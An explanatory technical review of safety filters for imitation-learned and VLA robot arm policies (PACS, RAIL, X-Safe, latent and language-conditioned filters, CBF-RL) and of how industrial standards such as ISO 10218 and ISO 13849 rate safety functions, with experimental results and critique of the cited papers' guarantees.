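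*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), which avoids much of this shift by braking the arm along its planned path. The arm passes through the same positions as it would without the filter, only later. PACS is designed for diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a chunk of actions step by step, but it also works with VLAs. The policies in the real-world experiments receive camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so a slow or stationary arm doesn't give them unfamiliar inputs.

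Earlier filters of this type accepted one target at a time and planned for the arm to stop there. Given a chunk of closely spaced actions, the arm would either move slowly from one to the next or skip some actions. PACS computes the fastest smooth trajectory through the whole chunk that respects the joints' limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This takes about 5 ms per chunk. A safety check takes 0.2 ms, so it can run at every 1 ms tick.

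PACS has two modes. In one, the arm must come to rest before it could touch a person. In the other, it may touch the person if its kinetic energy is below a limit for the exposed body part.

### Success rates with and without PACS

In simulation, a ball moved across the tabletop in fixed patterns while the arm lifted a cube, put a can in a bin or fitted a square nut over a peg. Each number in the results table comes from 100 runs.

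| Controller | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS trajectories, checks off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| PACS, no contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |
| One action at a time, no contact | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| CBF filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Braking had no clear effect on PACS's success rate, which was about the same with its checks on or off. The larger drop, from 91% to 70%, came from replacing the original controller. Römer and colleagues think the likely cause is the conversion of gripper poses into joint angles, which adds small errors. Their real-robot policies output changes in joint angle directly, so they don't need this conversion.

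The real tasks put the arm much closer to people. In the sorting task, a person took green blocks from the table while the robot collected the red ones. In the handover task, the robot took a block from a person's hand. In the feeding task, it put a fork through the mouth hole of a printed face; a real person took part only in a separate demonstration, which was not counted. Each row covers 30 runs with the filter off and 30 with it on.

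| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Success, PACS | Time spent breaking a safety rule, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA (a small VLA) | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The robot broke a rule in every run without PACS and in none with it, though breaking a rule here doesn't necessarily mean hitting anyone. Römer and colleagues had predicted that PACS would change the success rate by no more than five percentage points. The results fit that prediction but can't confirm it, because the uncertainty is about ten points either way even with all 240 runs combined.

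They also ran a CBF filter on the real sorting task. It succeeded in 43% of runs, against 80% for PACS.

### Was the CBF baseline a fair one?

The gap on the sorting task is too large to be due to chance. The recorded paths also fit Römer and colleagues' explanation, since the CBF often pushed the arm outside the region the demonstrations covered, and the policy struggled to recover.

However, the comparison changes both how the filter detects danger and how it responds. A CBF can also keep the robot on its planned path. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) uses one for self-driving cars that holds the planned steering fixed and adjusts only the speed. In a set of simulated scenes where the original planner always crashed, this system cut the collision rate to 10.29%. A fairer test of reachable sets against CBFs would let both filters brake along the path.

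Converting chunks into trajectories may also matter. It improved PACS's results in simulation by 28 percentage points, so if the CBF worked on single actions, part of the gap is not due to deflection.

The hazards also suited braking. The ball kept moving and the person eventually withdrew their hand, so the robot could succeed by waiting. If a box had blocked the path, PACS would have kept the robot stopped in front of it indefinitely, while a CBF might have steered the robot around it. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work.

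The AEGIS filter also shows that deflection needn't ruin a policy, since π0.5 completed more tasks with it than without it.

Huang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PACS, later made the policy itself more tolerant of a CBF. They kept the number of demonstrations fixed but varied the route, for example by curving the path or shifting it to one side. On a real arm with obstacles across its usual path, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 0% for ordinary policies to up to 90%. Varied demonstrations also worked better than the same number of ordinary ones on both VLAs they tested.

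The paper proves that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to p_S if the new demonstrations are closer to p_S than the old ones. The experiment is better evidence than this proof, because the proved result is almost true by definition. Nobody can check its condition in advance either, since p_S depends on the filter and the scene.

The CBF baseline therefore seems fair for a common case where an engineer adds an off-the-shelf filter to a policy trained on narrow demonstrations and people move in and out of the workspace. The comparison doesn't show that CBFs in general are worse for learned policies.

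### RAIL: a reachability filter for fixed obstacles

A year before PACS, *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) added a reachability filter to imitation-learned policies. RAIL checks the whole volume that the arm would sweep through before its next plan. It then uses an optimiser to look for a backup plan that brings the arm safely to rest from there. The backup can stay close to the policy's plan but doesn't have to follow the same path.

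RAIL assumes full observation, meaning that the filter receives the robot's true state and the position and physical properties of every relevant object. It also has to predict what the policy will observe after the current actions, because the next plan is computed while the arm is still moving. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard for policies that use camera images.

The filter also assumes that joint acceleration stays within the maximum taken from the demonstrations, plus a small margin. It uses this limit to bound how far each joint can turn between two planned points. A policy in an unfamiliar state might command a higher acceleration, and the arm could then leave the volume that the filter checked unless the motor controller enforces the same limit.

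In the tests, a point robot crossed two mazes and an arm moved a can out of clutter. The arm used either a diffusion policy or ACT, another imitation-learned policy that outputs chunks of actions.

| Task and policy | Success without RAIL | Safe success without RAIL | Safe success with RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 97% |
| Large maze, diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 95% |
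| Can in clutter, diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| Can in clutter, ACT | 74% | 62% | 58% |

RAIL eliminated collisions in all four cases. The maze results exaggerate its benefit because Jung and colleagues deliberately trained the maze policy on data that included collisions. In the can task, the policies had learned to shove the clutter aside. RAIL prevented this, which helped the diffusion policy find safe routes but caused ACT to lose more successes than it gained.

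Replanning more often made the filter less disruptive. Across eight diffusion policies, RAIL raised safe success by an average of 9 percentage points when the arm executed 8 actions per plan, but by 2 when it executed 16. For ACT, safe success rose by an average of 2 points with 8 actions per plan and fell by an average of 7 with 16.

On a real arm, RAIL took 0.42 seconds to compute each plan. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 21 cm in that time, so RAIL is better suited to avoiding stationary obstacles, such as the wine glasses on a table in its tests, than a moving hand.

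### X-Safe: shrinking the command

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact geometry with random sampling. Its filter needs a simulator that can check whether a given set of joint angles causes a collision. At each step, the filter tests 1,024 random sets of joint angles from a region around the arm's current ones. If too many collide, it cuts away part of the region with flat planes and samples again. Once few enough collide, it treats the remaining region as safe.

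It then scales the policy's command without changing its direction in joint space, a technique known as action masking:

$$a_{safe} = \frac{\lVert q_P - q\rVert}{\lVert q_A - q\rVert}\,a$$

Here q is the current set of joint angles, q_A is the furthest point the arm may reach in that direction in one step, and q_P is the point where the safe region ends. If the safe region extends only halfway to q_A, the filter halves every command in that direction, including small ones that were already safe. The arm therefore slows as it approaches an obstacle.

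The guarantee is probabilistic. With the published settings, at most 2% of the region should be in collision, with 99.5% confidence for each action. The paper's formula gives about 2,100 samples per test for these settings, roughly twice the number used. That many samples is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the true confidence may still be close to 99.5%.

More seriously, the guarantee covers the region as a whole, not the command that the robot executes. It applies to the executed command only if the policy picks commands uniformly from the region, which a policy heading for an obstacle doesn't do. Even a 2% chance of collision per step would allow about 21 colliding steps in an average episode. The guarantee also assumes that the scene hardly changes while the arm moves.

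The measured results were much better than that. Beaudin and colleagues repeated the can task for 200 episodes in simulation:

| Controller | Task success | Time steps in collision | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 steps |
| With RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 steps |
| With X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 steps |

The paper's text gives 0.02% for X-Safe instead of 0.04%. RAIL had no collisions in its designers' own tests, so one of its assumptions probably failed in this rerun.

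On a second, real arm, a camera-based policy hit an added obstacle in all 25 runs. With X-Safe it hit nothing in 25 runs, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 11%. The success rate fell from 52% to 44%, and the average successful run took 97 seconds instead of 54.

### When the arm stops and stays stopped

A filter that only stops the arm can be perfectly safe and still prevent it from doing its task. In Thumm and Althoff's first experiment, about 25% of episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person stood in the way.

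Deadlocks are harder to escape when the obstacle is fixed, because the scene stays the same after the arm brakes and the policy plans much the same path again. Randomness can help, since a diffusion policy may produce a different plan from the same image. In one of RAIL's episodes, the policy repeatedly proposed unsafe plans until it happened to produce one that fit through a narrow gap.

X-Safe has a different fallback. When it can't confirm a safe region in time, which happens in about 4% of steps, it moves the arm towards the middle of the best region it has found. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced this with a simple stop, success fell from 66% to 44% as the arm got stuck near obstacles. But the fallback moves the arm when the statistical test has failed, so the guarantee doesn't cover those steps. On the real arm, it also caused a livelock in which the fallback kept backing the arm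 away and the policy kept driving it forward again.

Ordinary code could detect a standstill and call a person or a conventional planner. A planner's detour would take the policy into unfamiliar states again, but at least the arm would be moving slowly and under supervision.

### Where a stop is not safe

The induction argument holds only if a stationary arm is harmless. This is a reasonable assumption for an arm in open space, even if someone bumps into it, as happened in about 10% of Thumm and Althoff's episodes. It's less reasonable when the arm stops with someone's hand trapped against a table, or while it is pouring hot water. Ku and Lyu similarly note that emergency braking can itself be hazardous for cars in dense traffic.

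Thumm and colleagues' filter checks in advance whether a body part could be trapped between the arm and a fixed surface, or between two links of the arm, and applies a much stricter energy limit if so. For a tool with an edge, the limit for a hand is 0.375 J if the hand can move away and 0.02 J if it can't. The 4 kg example arm could therefore touch a free hand at 0.43 m/s but a trapped one at only 0.10 m/s. For the fork near a person's eye, Römer and colleagues set the limit at 0.001 J, which is 0.02 m/s for the same arm.

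These limits apply to the first impact. An arm that has stopped against a hand can still press on it, so Thumm and colleagues added a force sensor and a separate reaction that takes effect within 100 ms.

### The cost of caution

The way a filter uses its reachable sets strongly affects how much work the robot gets done. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still. They then simulated how much of its own work the robot would have completed beside them.

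| Rule | Share of unfiltered work completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Stop at the last safe moment, using reachable sets | 59.2% |
| Allow gentle contact, assume any contact could trap | 82.3% |
| Allow gentle contact, check whether trapping is possible | 92.6% |

The sets in the second row are cautious because they assume a person might lunge at the arm at any moment, which people rarely do. Allowing gentle contact recovers most of the lost time, since the arm only has to slow down. In a test with a real robot and a person who could react to it, the second rule achieved 55.9% and the fourth 93.7%, close to the simulated figures.

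Allowing the extra speed also requires assuming that people don't move into the arm hard enough to hurt themselves, because the energy limits cover only the robot's motion. If a 0.6 kg hand swings at 1.6 m/s into an arm approaching at 0.5 m/s, the impact involves about 1.15 J, more than twice the 0.49 J limit for a hand hit by a blunt part. Even if the arm were stationary, the impact would involve 0.67 J.

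## Learned safety filters for hazards that geometry cannot describe

A robot with the PACS filter can brake before it touches anyone and still spill a bag of sweets on the table. The filter's reachable sets describe where the arm could be, but a spill depends on what the arm is holding and how it moves, so no boundary in the robot's coordinates separates the motions that cause spills from the ones that don't.

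*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives examples of failures that motivate learning the safety layer, such as coffee that overflows because a robot pours too fast, or dishes that fall when it pulls a mug out of a cupboard. Anyone can recognise these failures in a photograph, but it is much harder to specify which motions lead to them, because an engineer would need equations for liquids, soft objects such as bags, and everything they touch. The severity of a failure can also depend on where it happens. *To Do or Not to Do* gives the example of a spill, which is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may be less of one in a factory.

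A geometric barrier can cause a spill. When the arm in the running example stops from 0.5 m/s within 6.25 mm, any coffee in its cup keeps moving at 0.5 m/s, which is fast enough to climb about 13 mm up the side.

Supporters of learned filters therefore propose that people label images of failures, and that networks learn from the robot's own recordings which motions lead to such failures.

### How a latent safety filter works

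Nakamura and colleagues call their design a latent safety filter. It has three learned parts:

1. **A world model.** An encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's own measurements into a list of numbers, the latent state z. A second network predicts the next latent state z′ from the current one and an action a.
2. **A failure classifier.** This network, ℓ(z), gives a positive number for safe states and a negative one for failures. It learns from images that people have labelled.
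3. **A value function.** This network, V(z), scores whether the robot can still avoid failure.

The value function should satisfy

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

V is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot would encounter from now on if it always took the safest action. If V is negative, the system is "doomed to fail despite the best efforts" (*When World Models Lie*, 2026). Control engineers call this calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

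For the arm in the running example, if ℓ is the distance to the forbidden region, V is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. This is the same function used earlier to include the braking distance in a CBF. A latent filter is trained to approximate the equivalent function for a bag of sweets, where nobody can derive the formula.

A computer can solve the equation on a grid when the system has only a few variables. A latent state can have hundreds, so the designers approximate V by reinforcement learning. This training uses the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more. It also trains a safety policy to choose the action with the highest score.

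At run time, the world model predicts the state that the task policy's next command would lead to. If that state's score is above a threshold, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. The design is therefore a command filter, but on the real robot it made only 15 decisions a second. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 33 mm between decisions, so the filter is too slow to replace a barrier in the servo loop.

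### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a problem that can be solved exactly, in which a simulated car has to steer around a round obstacle. They chose 250 starting states from which the exact solution avoids the obstacle. The filter, which received only images and the car's heading, kept the car safe for 240 of these starts. A version that learned from the car's true position kept it safe for 246. Working from images therefore made the filter only slightly less reliable here, where 2,000 recordings of random driving covered the area well.

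In a hardware test, a Franka arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed the robot spilling sweets, and people labelled the failures by hand. The task policy was deliberately trained to lift the bag by the closed end, using demonstrations in which the opening had been sealed from the inside so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and three of those spills were of a single sweet each. The improvement is large, but the 95% confidence interval for the filtered spill rate is wide, from about 8% to 55%.

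The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the predictor had learned only how a Skittles bag moves, and an M&M's bag is stiffer.

Gaps in the training data can make the filter too strict or too lax. When the car's data contained no right turns, the filter rated a state as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The opposite error is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes world models that make false predictions in unfamiliar situations, so the filter gives good scores to states that lead to failure. This can happen even when the training data included that kind of failure.

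A filter can also distinguish only what its encoder preserves, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains. If a full mug and an empty one produce the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, so it either slows the robot unnecessarily when the mug is empty or lets the full one spill. Some designers address this by adding the failure labels to the world model's training, and others train a separate encoder on those labels.

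### Why these filters switch abruptly

The original filter gives the task policy full control until the score reaches the threshold, then gives full control to the safety policy. Training rewarded the safety policy only for staying away from failure, so it tends to leave the bag on the table.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced the switch with a CBF rule, which changes a command only as much as it has to. Their filter, LatentCBF, looks for the action closest to the policy's own that satisfies

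$$Q(z,a) - \varepsilon \ge \alpha\,\bigl(V(z) - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

Q(z, a) is the score after taking action a, and ε is a small margin for learning errors. The constant α, between 0 and 1, limits how much one step may lower the score. If α is 0.9, a step may lower the score by at most a tenth of its current value.

This rule doesn't work well with the original value function, and the running arm shows why. Suppose the classifier outputs +1 outside the forbidden region and −1 inside. For an arm approaching at 0.5 m/s, the two kinds of margin give these scores:

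| Distance to the region | V from a yes-or-no classifier | V from a distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | +1 | 43.75 mm |
| 20 mm | +1 | 13.75 mm |
| 7 mm | +1 | 0.75 mm |
| 6 mm | −1 | −0.25 mm |

Using the distance lets the rule slow the arm in time because the score falls steadily, whereas the classifier rates all actions as equally safe until the arm can no longer stop.

People can easily label a picture as "spilled" or "not spilled", but not with a distance to the next spill. LatentCBF gets a gradual score from the same labels. During training, the software picks points on the straight line between a safe latent state and a failed one, and adds a penalty wherever the classifier's slope differs from a small target β:

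$$\left(\lVert\nabla\ell(z)\rVert - \beta\right)^2$$

In a simulated car test, this gradient penalty cut the largest jump in ℓ within one time step from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate.

The paper also proves that the steepness of V is at most a fixed multiple of the steepness of ℓ. This theorem describes the smoothness of V and does not guarantee safety. At the discount factor used in training, it applies only if nearby states move apart by no more than about 0.5% per step. A bag slipping out of a gripper could easily exceed that limit, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in a learned latent space.

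In a second change to the training data, LatentCBF has about half of the simulated episodes follow the task policy instead of the safety policy. A safety policy may never grasp the bag, so a value function trained only on its behaviour has little basis for scoring an action that drags the bag along the table. Without the task-policy episodes, the filter allowed erratic motions and spilled in 20% of trials of a fixed, unsafe lift. But the change partly fits the filter to one task policy, so retraining that policy may mean retraining the filter. The proof for the skull-surgery robot, by contrast, holds for any source of commands.

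### Sixty lifts with each filter

The hardware test used a policy trained on both safe and unsafe grasps. Nakamura and colleagues ran 20 lifts from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the policy spilled in every lift from the first position, in none from the second, and in 85% from the third.

| Filter | Spills | Success, first start | Success, second start | Success, third start | Success overall |
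|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| Abrupt switch | 0% | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% |
| CBF rule without gradient penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but LatentCBF also let the robot complete the task. From the first starting state, it steered the policy to a safe grasp every time, while with the other two filters the robot usually did not lift the bag.

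From the third start, LatentCBF stalled in 12 of 20 lifts. In some of these (Nakamura and colleagues don't say how many), the filter had pushed the arm into positions outside the policy's training data, and the policy could not recover. Other deflecting filters cause the same distribution shift, so a smoother filter reduces the problem without removing it.

### One filter for many instructions

Each of these filters guards against one kind of failure and must be retrained for each new rule. *AnySafe* (2025) relaxes this limit by letting the user supply an image of the situation to avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses a sentence instead, such as "avoid the milk box". It uses the encoder of the VLA π0.5 to combine the camera images, the sentence and the robot's joint readings into one latent state, so the same scene can get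 a different score under a different rule.

They compared this single filter with separate filters, each trained for one rule. All tests were in simulation, with 50 scenes per task. In the last column, the language filter received the exact positions of all objects and a coded version of the rule instead of images and a sentence.

| Measure | No filter | Separate filters, images | One filter, images | One filter, exact data |
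|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions while moving a block | 76% | 56% | 46% | 46% |
| Collisions while wiping a table | 84% | 58% | 72% | 48% |
| Three blocks grasped in the stated order | 0% | 74% | 80% | 82% |
| Four blocks grasped in the stated order | 0% | 50% | 64% | 94% |

One network can evidently cover several rules about as well as separate networks can, except in the wiping task. But the safety layer is weak, because it still allows a collision in nearly half of all episodes. With images, it also reduced success at moving the block from 100% to 40% and the share of dirt wiped away from 62% to 6%.

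The filter responded to the wording. In scenes with two objects, Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm towards each in turn. While moving a block, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With objects absent from the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the distinction was gone. New block colours made no difference with three blocks, but with four, the share grasped in the right order fell from 64% to 44%. The paper describes this as partial transfer, which seems accurate for the colours but seems to overstate the result for the obstacles.

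Tabbara and colleagues give spilling and toppling as reasons for a language-conditioned filter, but they did not test either. The danger signal during training was a distance measured by the simulator, so the experiment tests instruction following in a geometric setting.

That distance was used because vision-language models weren't good enough at judging whether the robot had broken a rule, given an image and the text of the rule. Eleven such models were tested on 250 images with a failure and 250 without, so a model that never reported a failure would score 50% overall.

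| Model | Failures caught | Safe images passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56% | 95% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 91% | 72% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 86% | 36% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Five of the eleven models caught fewer than one failure in ten. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most, but it would also have stopped the robot in almost two thirds of the safe scenes. The test was hard because any shift or tilt of an object named in the rule counted as a failure, and a single image may not show where that object started. But the models only had to recognize failures that had already happened, which is easier than predicting them in time to stop the robot, as a filter must. Newer models may do better, but Tabbara and colleagues reasonably conclude that such models should at most help to label training data.

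### Training the barrier into a humanoid

Training can also build the barrier into the policy. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) starts from a hand-written geometric barrier, such as the distance to a pillar. While the policy learns in simulation, ordinary code corrects each unsafe action with the CBF rule, and each correction lowers the reward. The real robot then runs the policy without this code.

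They measured the effect on a simulated point robot in 1,000 random obstacle courses. The table gives the share of courses it completed.

| What training included | Filter kept at run time | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The second row supports the worry about training a policy behind a filter. The policy came to depend on the filter's corrections, and without them it did worse than a policy with no safety training. Most of the benefit came from the penalty. Adding the filter clearly helped only when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. In that case, the policy trained with both completed 91.7% of courses, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

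Yang and colleagues prove that, for a point that moves exactly as commanded, the corrected actions keep the barrier function above a slowly decaying bound, apart from an error that shrinks with the time step. The proof covers the filtered steps in training but not the network after the filter is removed, and the drop from 99.0% to 92.7% reflects that difference.

They give two reasons for removing the filter from a humanoid: limited computing power and noisy estimates of the robot's state. Computing power is a weak reason when there is only one obstacle, because their correction is a short formula that takes a few multiplications. Noisy estimates are a better reason, because a filter that acts on a wrong position can make a wrong correction. But their simulated disturbances affected the robot's motion rather than its sensing, so they did not test this problem. Under those disturbances, the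 robot still completed 99.0% of courses with the filter on.

In hardware tests, a Unitree G1 humanoid walked around obstacles that its operator's commands would have steered it into. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, on which a policy trained without the barrier stumbled. The paper does not report the number of trials or failures, so these runs show that the method can work on a real robot but not how often it fails.

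### A guarantee that the policy does its best

*To Do or Not to Do* uses "guarantee" in an unusual sense. A policy has an execution guarantee in a region if it reaches its own maximum success rate whenever it starts and stays there, so a policy that can succeed at most 70% of the time has a guarantee of 70%. The definition doesn't mention collisions, spills or injuries.

The region consists of gripper poses from which the camera sees the goal in a familiar way. To find it, the software varies the poses from the demonstrations and renders the image that the camera would record from each. It then calculates

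$$h(x) = \text{visibility}(x) \times \text{recognisability}(x)$$

Visibility is highest when the goal is in the middle of the image. Recognisability is computed by comparing the rendered image with the demonstration images using the policy's own vision network, and it falls quickly as the images become less alike. When the arm nears the edge of the region, a recovery controller changes the policy's command as little as possible to keep the arm inside.

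The mathematics has two errors, which look like slips that the working code must have avoided. First, both factors lie between 0 and 1, so h is never negative, and every pose belongs to the region under the paper's definition (h ≥ 0). Second, the inequality in the recovery condition is reversed. As printed, it limits how fast the arm may move deeper into the region, and at the edge it would allow only motion outwards or along the boundary. A more basic problem would remain after correcting these errors, because the argument shows at most that the arm stays where the camera can see the goal. That is also true of an arm that stands still, so it is only an assumption that the arm will reach the goal.

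On a real candy-sorting task, the controller raised a diffusion policy's success rate from 68% to 85%. When the researchers disturbed the arm and added unfamiliar objects, the rate was 83% with the controller and 45% without it. The experiments did not count harmful events.

### Proofs, statistical bounds and test results

These methods offer different kinds of assurance, and the word "safe" in a title doesn't reveal which.

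| Method | What the proof covers | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Original latent filter | Every avoidable failure, if the world model and classifier are right and V is exact | 4 spills in 15 lifts |
| LatentCBF | How steep V can be | No spills in 60 lifts |
| Language-conditioned filter | Nothing | Collisions in 46% and 72% of episodes |
| CBF-RL | The filtered training steps of an idealised robot | 92.7% of simulated courses completed without the filter |
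| Execution guarantee | Staying where the goal is recognisable, once the condition is corrected and if the robot moves as commanded | 85% success at sorting candy |

Only the first row contains a safety proof for the filter used at deployment, and that proof applies to an ideal version of the filter. The trained value function is an approximation, so Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurance. They say the same about LatentCBF.

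Trial counts can support a statistical bound instead. LatentCBF's 60 lifts without a spill give an upper bound of about 5% on the spill rate, at 95% confidence. But the policy never spilled from the second starting position even without the filter, so only 40 lifts tested it, and the bound from those is about 7%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 lifts without a spill.

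Unlike a proof, a statistical bound needs no model, but it holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Any number of successful lifts with Skittles would have been little evidence of success with M&M's. Retraining the policy also changes the conditions, so the trials have to start again.

### Hand-made barriers need perception too

Supporters of learned filters can reply that hand-made barriers also involve some learning. The CBF filters for VLAs, for instance, all use neural networks to find or classify the objects around the arm. This is a good objection to the claim that such a filter is proven safe from camera to motor.

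A virtual barrier can keep a robot arm off a person's side of the table using only the joint encoders and a boundary that an engineer measured once. Boundaries that stay in one place, like this one, don't need a learned safety filter.

When both kinds of filter rely on cameras, errors are easier to handle in a hand-made barrier than in a latent filter. A hand-made barrier uses a network to locate an object, and an engineer can check that location with a ruler. If the error is never more than 10 mm, moving the boundary by 10 mm covers it. A latent filter also uses networks to predict the motion, recognise the failure and score the danger. The switching thresholds in the two bag experiments were 0.3 and 0.05, on scales with no physical unit, so nobody can calculate how much margin a given camera error requires.

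Perfect perception wouldn't be enough either. In the block-moving task, the language-conditioned filter allowed collisions in 46% of episodes, whether it worked from images or from exact positions. At least in that task, much of the error must come from the learned value function, a source of error that a hand-made barrier doesn't have.

For spills, however, four in 15 lifts is far better than eleven, and the alternative to a learned filter may be no protection at all or a crude rule. For example, an engineer could limit the gripper's tilt and acceleration whenever it holds an open container. Ordinary code can enforce such limits, but they would also slow many harmless motions and wouldn't help with a bag that the robot has grasped by the wrong end.

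A robot can use both a learned filter and a geometric barrier if it applies the barrier last. The barrier's guarantee then holds whatever the filter outputs, just as it holds for any policy. If the two conflict, the arm will brake hard and may spill the coffee, which is the right choice when the barrier protects a person.

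## Safety-rated stops and limits in factories and humanoids

In a factory, a barrier that protects people must also pass an assessment, often by an engineer from a testing company such as TÜV Rheinland or SGS. The assessor checks the hardware as well as the barrier's rule, because a cable can come loose, an encoder can slip on its shaft, or a faulty transistor can keep powering a motor after the software has commanded a stop.

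The designers therefore first specify the barrier as a safety function, a written statement of what triggers it, what the robot then does, how quickly, and how often the function may fail. For the arm in the running example, the statement could begin "if the tool crosses this plane, the arm stops within 24 mm". The assessor reviews the design and then checks what happens when someone unplugs a sensor or corrupts a message.

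### Limits that factories already use

Assessors already accept a kind of virtual barrier known in ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, as safety-rated soft axis and space limiting. An axis limit bounds the angle of a joint, and a space limit bounds where the arm and its tool may go. Both replace the steel blocks that engineers used to bolt in a joint's way. A safety controller compares the measured position with the limit and stops the robot if the robot crosses it. The program that plans the motion can't change the limits, even if that program is a learned policy.

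This is a crude command filter. It passes every command until the arm crosses the limit, then replaces them all with a stop. The limit therefore has to be far enough outside the forbidden region for the arm to stop before reaching it. The example arm needs 24 mm with a 20 ms delay, but 156 mm if the safety controller takes 100 ms to react, because the policy can accelerate the arm to 1.5 m/s in that time. If a second safety function holds the speed at 0.5 m/s, the distance falls to 56 mm.

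Two other kinds of limit apply when people share the robot's space. The first, speed-and-separation monitoring, slows or stops the robot as a person approaches, using much the same calculation as the verified braking filters. With a reaction time of 100 ms and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the example arm needs a gap of about 256 mm, plus allowances for sensor error and for a hand that reaches ahead of the body.

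Power-and-force limiting permits contact but caps how hard the robot may press. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose content is now part of ISO 10218, limits a steady squeeze on the hand to 140 N. The example arm's motors can't exceed 80 N. But the specification also limits pressure, so a narrow tool can exceed the pressure limit at a force that would be acceptable with a padded gripper.

These limits still apply when a VLA controls the robot, but testing is harder. With a fixed program, an engineer can find the few places where the arm might trap a hand and measure the force there. A learned policy may bring the arm to any of those places in any posture, so the engineer has to test for the worst case.

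A certificate for the arm doesn't cover the whole installation either. Part 1 of the standard, ISO's *Robotics – Safety requirements* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Whoever adds the gripper and workpiece has to assess the combination, because an arm that is safe on its own can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

### How rarely a safety function may fail

A second standard, ISO 13849, grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed, so a fault that only makes the arm stop unnecessarily doesn't count.

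| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one, for a robot that never rests |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The required level depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. Robot makers commonly aim for level d. Mantis Robotics (2026), for instance, announced that SGS had certified its fenceless arm, with all safety functions at level d.

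These rates are far below the error rates of learned policies. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. If those movements fill a 20-hour working day, that is five mistakes an hour, or five million times the upper limit for level d. The two figures measure different things, since most of these mistakes hurt nobody, but the comparison shows why the safety function can't rely on the policy.

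Field experience can't establish such low rates either. Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged warehouse robot Digit, has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if no safety function had failed in that time, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is low enough only for level a. Supporting level d this way would take three million failure-free hours.

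Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the components and the way they are connected. Suppose one channel, consisting of a sensor, a processor and a switch, fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. That is level a. Two such channels that can each stop the robot, with a check of both every 24 hours, fail independently on the same day at a rate of about

$$\lambda^2 T = (10^{-5})^2 \times 24 = 2.4 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{per hour}$$

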